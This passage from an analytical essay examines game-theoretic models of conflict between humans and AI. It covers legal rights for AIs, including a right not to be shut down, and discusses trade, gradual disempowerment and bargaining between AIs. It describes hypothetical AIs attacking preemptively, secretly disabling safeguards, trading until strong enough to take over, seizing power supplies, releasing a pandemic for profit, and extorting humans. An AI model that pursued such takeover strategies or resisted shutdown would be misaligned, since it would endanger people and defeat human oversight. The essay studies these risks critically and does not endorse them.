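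Such a system would also create new dangers. The AI would have a reason to attack before humans finished building the system, or to disable it in secret. A false alarm could set it off. Even if it worked perfectly, some risk of war would remain every year, and a small yearly risk adds up over centuries.

It is also unclear whether such a balance would last. AI could keep improving for as long as developers, or the AIs themselves, found better algorithms and built more chips. Unless humans grew stronger at a similar rate, perhaps with the help of AIs they trusted, the balance would give way to AI dominance. Dominance could be stable even if AI never stopped improving, because if humans already had only a 1% chance of winning a war, a stronger AI could reduce that chance by at most one percentage point.

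### A right not to be shut down

Salib and Goldstein ask whether changes in the law could give both sides a reason to avoid war. The simplest change would be to give AIs a right not to be permanently switched off or deleted. A company could still make its AI work almost entirely for the company's benefit, but the threat of a legal penalty would lead the company to treat the AI somewhat better.

In their example, the right raises the payoff of an AI that obeys exploitative humans from 0 to 1,500, and lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI now does better by obeying than by rebelling, which would give it 1,000. Humans do better by exploiting the AI than by leaving it alone, which would give them 3,000. Neither side would gain by changing its behaviour, so there is no war. But this peace depends on humans continuing to exploit the AI. If they left it alone, it could get 5,000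 by attacking them.

A small change in the payoffs makes this peace impossible. Humans have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, and keep more than 3,000 to make exploitation worthwhile for themselves. They can do both if a lone attacker gets 5,000. If a lone attacker gets only 3,999, humans who give up 1,001 keep 2,998, so they would rather leave the AI alone. But then the AI would attack, because it would get 3,999 instead of the 3,000 it gets when neither side attacks.

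The right may lose its effect more gradually than this suggests. Salib and Goldstein look for an outcome in which each side makes one definite choice. If the sides can also choose at random, the game with 3,999 has an outcome in which the AI attacks only about 0.2% of the time. With 3,200, the AI attacks about 44% of the time.

Their other objection, that an AI would have little reason to trust the right, seems stronger. The right takes from humans whatever it gives the AI, so humans would always be tempted to take it back, especially if they expected the AI to become much stronger. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to attack first.

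### Rights to trade

A contract is easier to trust because both sides gain from it and a court can enforce it. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller each get 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if neither does. Without contract law, one who cheats an honest partner gets 5 and the partner gets nothing, so neither can trust the other. If a court makes the cheat pay compensation, the cheat ends up with only 2, so both do better by keeping the bargain.

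An AI could trade only if it had the right to make enforceable contracts, to own property so that humans couldn't take its earnings, and to sue anyone who damaged it or its property. Companies already have these rights. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals.

Humans and an AI could not just sign a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. The reason to keep the peace would instead be the value of future trade. At 3 per trade, 1,667 trades bring each side 5,001, slightly more than a lone attacker gets. With enough trade, the game becomes:

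| | AI trades | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans trade | More than 5,000 each | 0, 5,000 |
| Humans attack | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Each side does better to trade if it expects the other to trade, but still does better to attack if it expects an attack, because 1,000 is more than nothing. The rights therefore make peace possible but don't guarantee it, and leave the two sides in a game much like the one of mutual fear. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, but think peace would be the rational choice because trade is worth so much more than conflict.

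A side should accept a much higher risk of being attacked when peaceful trade is worth more. If trade brings each side 5,001, a side should trade only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is below about 0.1%. That threshold rises to 50% if trade brings 6,000, and to about 83% if it brings 10,000.

The model also gives a lone attacker 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. A real attacker could probably keep its earlier earnings, so past trade would give it no reason to hold back. It would hold back only if more than 1,667 trades were still to come. Salib and Goldstein also assume that neither side knows when trade will end. If both knew the date, each would plan to attack shortly before it, and each would then want to attack before the other did.

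They ignore that people, and perhaps AIs, care less about distant benefits, and say that accounting for this would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But sometimes no number of trades would be enough. If each side values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, as in the earlier examples, one trade a day forever is worth about 10,400. One trade a week forever is worth only about 1,500, so both sides would still prefer a successful attack.

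Research on humans gives some support to the idea that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded in the past. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite.

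Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914, and Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because it depended on American oil and the United States had cut off the supply. Dale Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that trade discourages war only while states expect it to continue. An AI that depended on humans for electricity might likewise become more dangerous if it expected them to cut off its power.

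War can still break out if only one side depends on the other. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, an unfinished extension of Salib and Goldstein's model, describes an AI that manages much of the supply chain and the power grid while humans still run the power plants and data centres. Attacking a peaceful AI would lower the humans' payoff from 3,500 to 3,000, but attacking peaceful humans would raise the AI's payoff from 3,500 to 4,000. Humans who knew this would attack as well, and each side would get 500.

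The draft also considers a deeper dependence, in which the AI needs human labour to maintain and expand its data centres. Peace then brings each side 4,000, while attacking alone would bring humans 2,000 or the AI 3,000. With these payoffs, peace can last as long as the AI thinks the chance of a human attack is below 67% and humans think the chance of an AI attack is below 80%. The numbers are invented, so we can't use them to work out how much trade would be enough. It still seems that growing dependence could make a war more destructive before it made one less likely, since mutual attack brings each side only 500 in both versions, compared with 1,000 without trade.

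### When to grant the rights

Salib and Goldstein think that humans should grant these rights no later than when the first AI reaches moderate power. People may not recognise that moment, so Salib and Goldstein would rather be too early than too late. An AI weak enough for humans to control would probably remain so after it had opened a bank account. They suggest granting the rights as soon as AIs can use them for their own benefit. The law treats children similarly, letting them cancel most contracts in case they have agreed to something foolish.

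Granting AIs rights early could also affect what later AIs expect. Humans could make a weak AI work for nothing, so they would give up something valuable by agreeing to share the gains. A later, stronger AI might take this as evidence that humans meant to trade with it rather than attack it. This could matter because, once the rights are in place, the main danger is that each side will attack out of fear of the other.

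One objection is that the rights might be hard to withdraw if they turned out to be a mistake. Salib and Goldstein reply that after a failed AI takeover or a similar disaster, people would unite against AIs, and the rights would probably not stop them. But this also makes the rights less reassuring to an AI. It could conclude that humans would ignore its rights in a crisis, when it needed them most, perhaps because of something another AI had done.

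In the 2024 draft of their article, Salib and Goldstein preferred delaying powerful AI agents until developers could make them reliably safe over giving AIs rights, but they doubted that such a delay would work worldwide.

### What humans could still sell

If humans had nothing to offer a very capable AI, it would lose no trade by attacking them. Salib and Goldstein reply with the theory of comparative advantage, which explains why it can make sense to hire someone who is worse at a job than you are. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of paid work. An accountant needs a full hour and charges $300, so she hires the accountant.

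An AI that was better than humans at everything might still hire them. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. Chips it uses to control repair robots can't be used to find primes, so it may prefer to pay humans to maintain its servers. The better it gets at finding primes, the more primes it gives up by doing the repairs itself. Trade could therefore become more valuable to the AI as its abilities grow.

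Whether this works depends on what the AI is short of. It could copy itself, so it would probably not be short of time, but it might be short of chips or electricity. Humans can live without advanced AI chips, so an AI that was short of chips could gain by hiring humans. But humans need energy, so if electricity was scarce and a human worker used more energy than a robot doing the same job, the AI would do better to use the robot. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI in this position would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. They think a very powerful AI might solve the shortage by helping to build fusion reactors. The AI might then just be short of something else that humans need, such as land.

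Even where comparative advantage holds, an AI might not keep the peace. The theory implies that the AI would do better to trade with humans than to ignore them, but taking their property might be better still. If all future trade was worth 3,000 to the AI and human land and power stations were worth 5,000, it would take them as long as doing so used up less than the difference. Humans might also earn too little to live on, because the AI would never pay them more than it would lose by doing the work itself, which could be less than the price of food.

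An AI that traded openly might also harm people in secret. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an online essay, supports legal rights for AIs. In a comment under it, the essay's author argued that an AI with roughly human abilities that only wanted paperclips would do better to buy them or make them legally than to steal them, because humans might imprison it or switch it off if it committed a crime. The comment also cited Fearon's bargaining theory as a reason to think that different goals need not lead to conflict. Another commenter replied that such an AI might still release a pandemic if it expected to profit, since AIs don't get sick.

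In the commenter's example, the AI could double its wealth by releasing the pandemic, but has a 40% chance of being caught. If being caught meant losing everything, the AI would on average end up with 1.2 times its current wealth, so it would go ahead. The chance of being caught would have to be above 50% to deter it.

Fearon's theory is not very reassuring here, because a deal that both sides prefer to fighting can still be terrible for one of them. As the commenter pointed out, the deal that averted a pandemic would be extortion. Humans would pay the AI not to start one, and it could then demand more.

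### Rights that postpone a war

An AI with property could buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein describe a scenario in which an AI of moderate power trades peacefully for years and uses its earnings to become stronger. It attacks once it can defeat humans without risk and no longer needs to trade with them. By then humans have no hope of winning, though they might have won an earlier war.

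Salib and Goldstein still think that rights would reduce the overall danger. In their model, conflict with a moderate-power AI is practically certain without rights, so at worst rights would delay it. This conclusion depends heavily on the prisoner's dilemma. If war is certain without rights and humans have an even chance of winning, they lose half the time, so granting rights is better if it leads to a later defeat less than half the time. But if war without rights is only 20% likely, humans lose 10% of the time, and rights are better only if the chance of a later defeat is below 10%.

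Salib and Goldstein would combine AI rights with legal duties, to prevent an AI from using those rights to become overwhelmingly strong. The duties would forbid an AI to improve itself without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence. It might also have to record how it used its computing power and give regulators copies of itself. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs rights to privacy, self-improvement or reproduction.

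Rights would make these duties easier to enforce, because an AI that owns property has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalties on how much a violation helped the AI escape human control, since the violation might not have caused any harm yet. But humans would have to detect the violation and be strong enough to impose the penalty. The duties might therefore work well for a weak AI and fail for one close to overpowering humans.

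If the duties failed, the attack would come after years of peaceful trade, perhaps when most people believed that relations with AI had settled. It might be too one-sided to count as a war. In that case, the risk of war would still have peaked during the transition, but the greatest danger to humans would have come later.

### Dominance, and losing influence without a fight

Under AI dominance, war would be unlikely because humans could not resist much. How well they lived would depend on what the AI wanted. It might cure their diseases and stop them from fighting each other if it cared about them, or get rid of them when it needed their land if it didn't. Even if the AI helped them, they would have no way to make it continue.

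AI might also become dominant without attacking anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that a series of small advances in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, even if no AI were hostile, as people slowly lost influence over the systems that run society. For example, a government that got its revenue from AI companies and its security from AI weapons would need its citizens' work or support less, and would have less reason to listen to them.

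*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how this could happen through the labour market. As AI became more capable and more widely used, it would replace human workers until many could no longer afford basic necessities. No single AI would be responsible, so preventing harm would in large part mean managing how society used AI and making sure people's needs were met. Even a gradual decline could end suddenly if small disruptions weakened society until one serious event caused it to collapse.

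Peaceful trade with AIs would not necessarily prevent this. People could be free to sell their work and still earn less from it every year, while AIs and their owners bought most of the land and paid for most of the political campaigns. Similarly, in the bargaining model's earlier example of a slow power shift, the declining side ended up with only 8% of the benefits without ever having a good reason to fight.

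However, people might resist such a decline. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that the scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans lose power. But unemployed people could vote to restrict AI, go on strike or attack data centres, and governments that still depended on them might take their side. If people waited too long, they might fight with little chance of winning. In the example where humans had only a 10% chance of winning, they still preferred war if the AI would otherwise leave them nothing.

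Kulveit and colleagues think that preventing a gradual loss of human influence would take a great deal of research, regulation and international cooperation. It may be harder to build support for this than for defence against a hostile AI, because there would be no attack to point to and many people would benefit from each step towards losing influence.

### Commitments among advanced AIs

Even if AI dominated humans, different AIs might fight each other. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni considers two AIs, Alice and Bob, that want the same resource. Before they bargain, each can commit to a policy in a way the other can verify, for example by handing its decisions to a successor with particular goals. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If Alice has committed to getting 50% and Bob to getting 70%, no division can satisfy both. Each then does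 what it had planned in case bargaining failed, which could be leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict.

Binding commitments could remove the main reason for a preventive war during the transition. In the earlier example, where humans' chance of winning was about to fall from 0.70 to 0.10, humans would do at least as well by waiting as by fighting if the AI could prove that it would always leave them at least 56% of the benefits. But they would have to understand the proof. DiGiovanni points out that whether a commitment is credible depends on who needs to believe it. Another AI might be able to check a promise written into an AI's code even if no human could.

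Binding commitments could also cause wars. Each AI has a reason to commit early to a large share, so that the other has to give way. If both do so before learning what the other has done, neither can back down. For example, if each tossed a coin to decide whether to demand 50% or 70%, their demands would total more than 100% three times out of four. Such a war doesn't require a power shift or disagreement about who would win, so it could happen long after the transition. It could harm humans even if neither AI was hostile to them.

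More sophisticated commitments might avoid some of these clashes. Alice could commit to demanding everything if she can prove that Bob will give in, and otherwise to accepting half. She might also refuse to find out what Bob has committed to, so that he gains nothing by trying to pressure her. But Bob could do the same, and then both might commit to incompatible demands.

Salib and Goldstein look for outcomes in which each side's choice is the best response to the other's. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that advanced AIs would reach such an outcome, because each may be wrong about what the other will commit to. His model leaves out private information, partly believable commitments, the effect of an AI's reputation on its later bargains, and the choices of human developers, who might train AIs to be more cooperative.

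DiGiovanni suggests that AIs might learn to make commitments that allow renegotiation under certain conditions. Two AIs that had made incompatible demands could still reach a deal. The conditions would need careful design, because an AI that could always back down later would risk less by demanding too much at the start.
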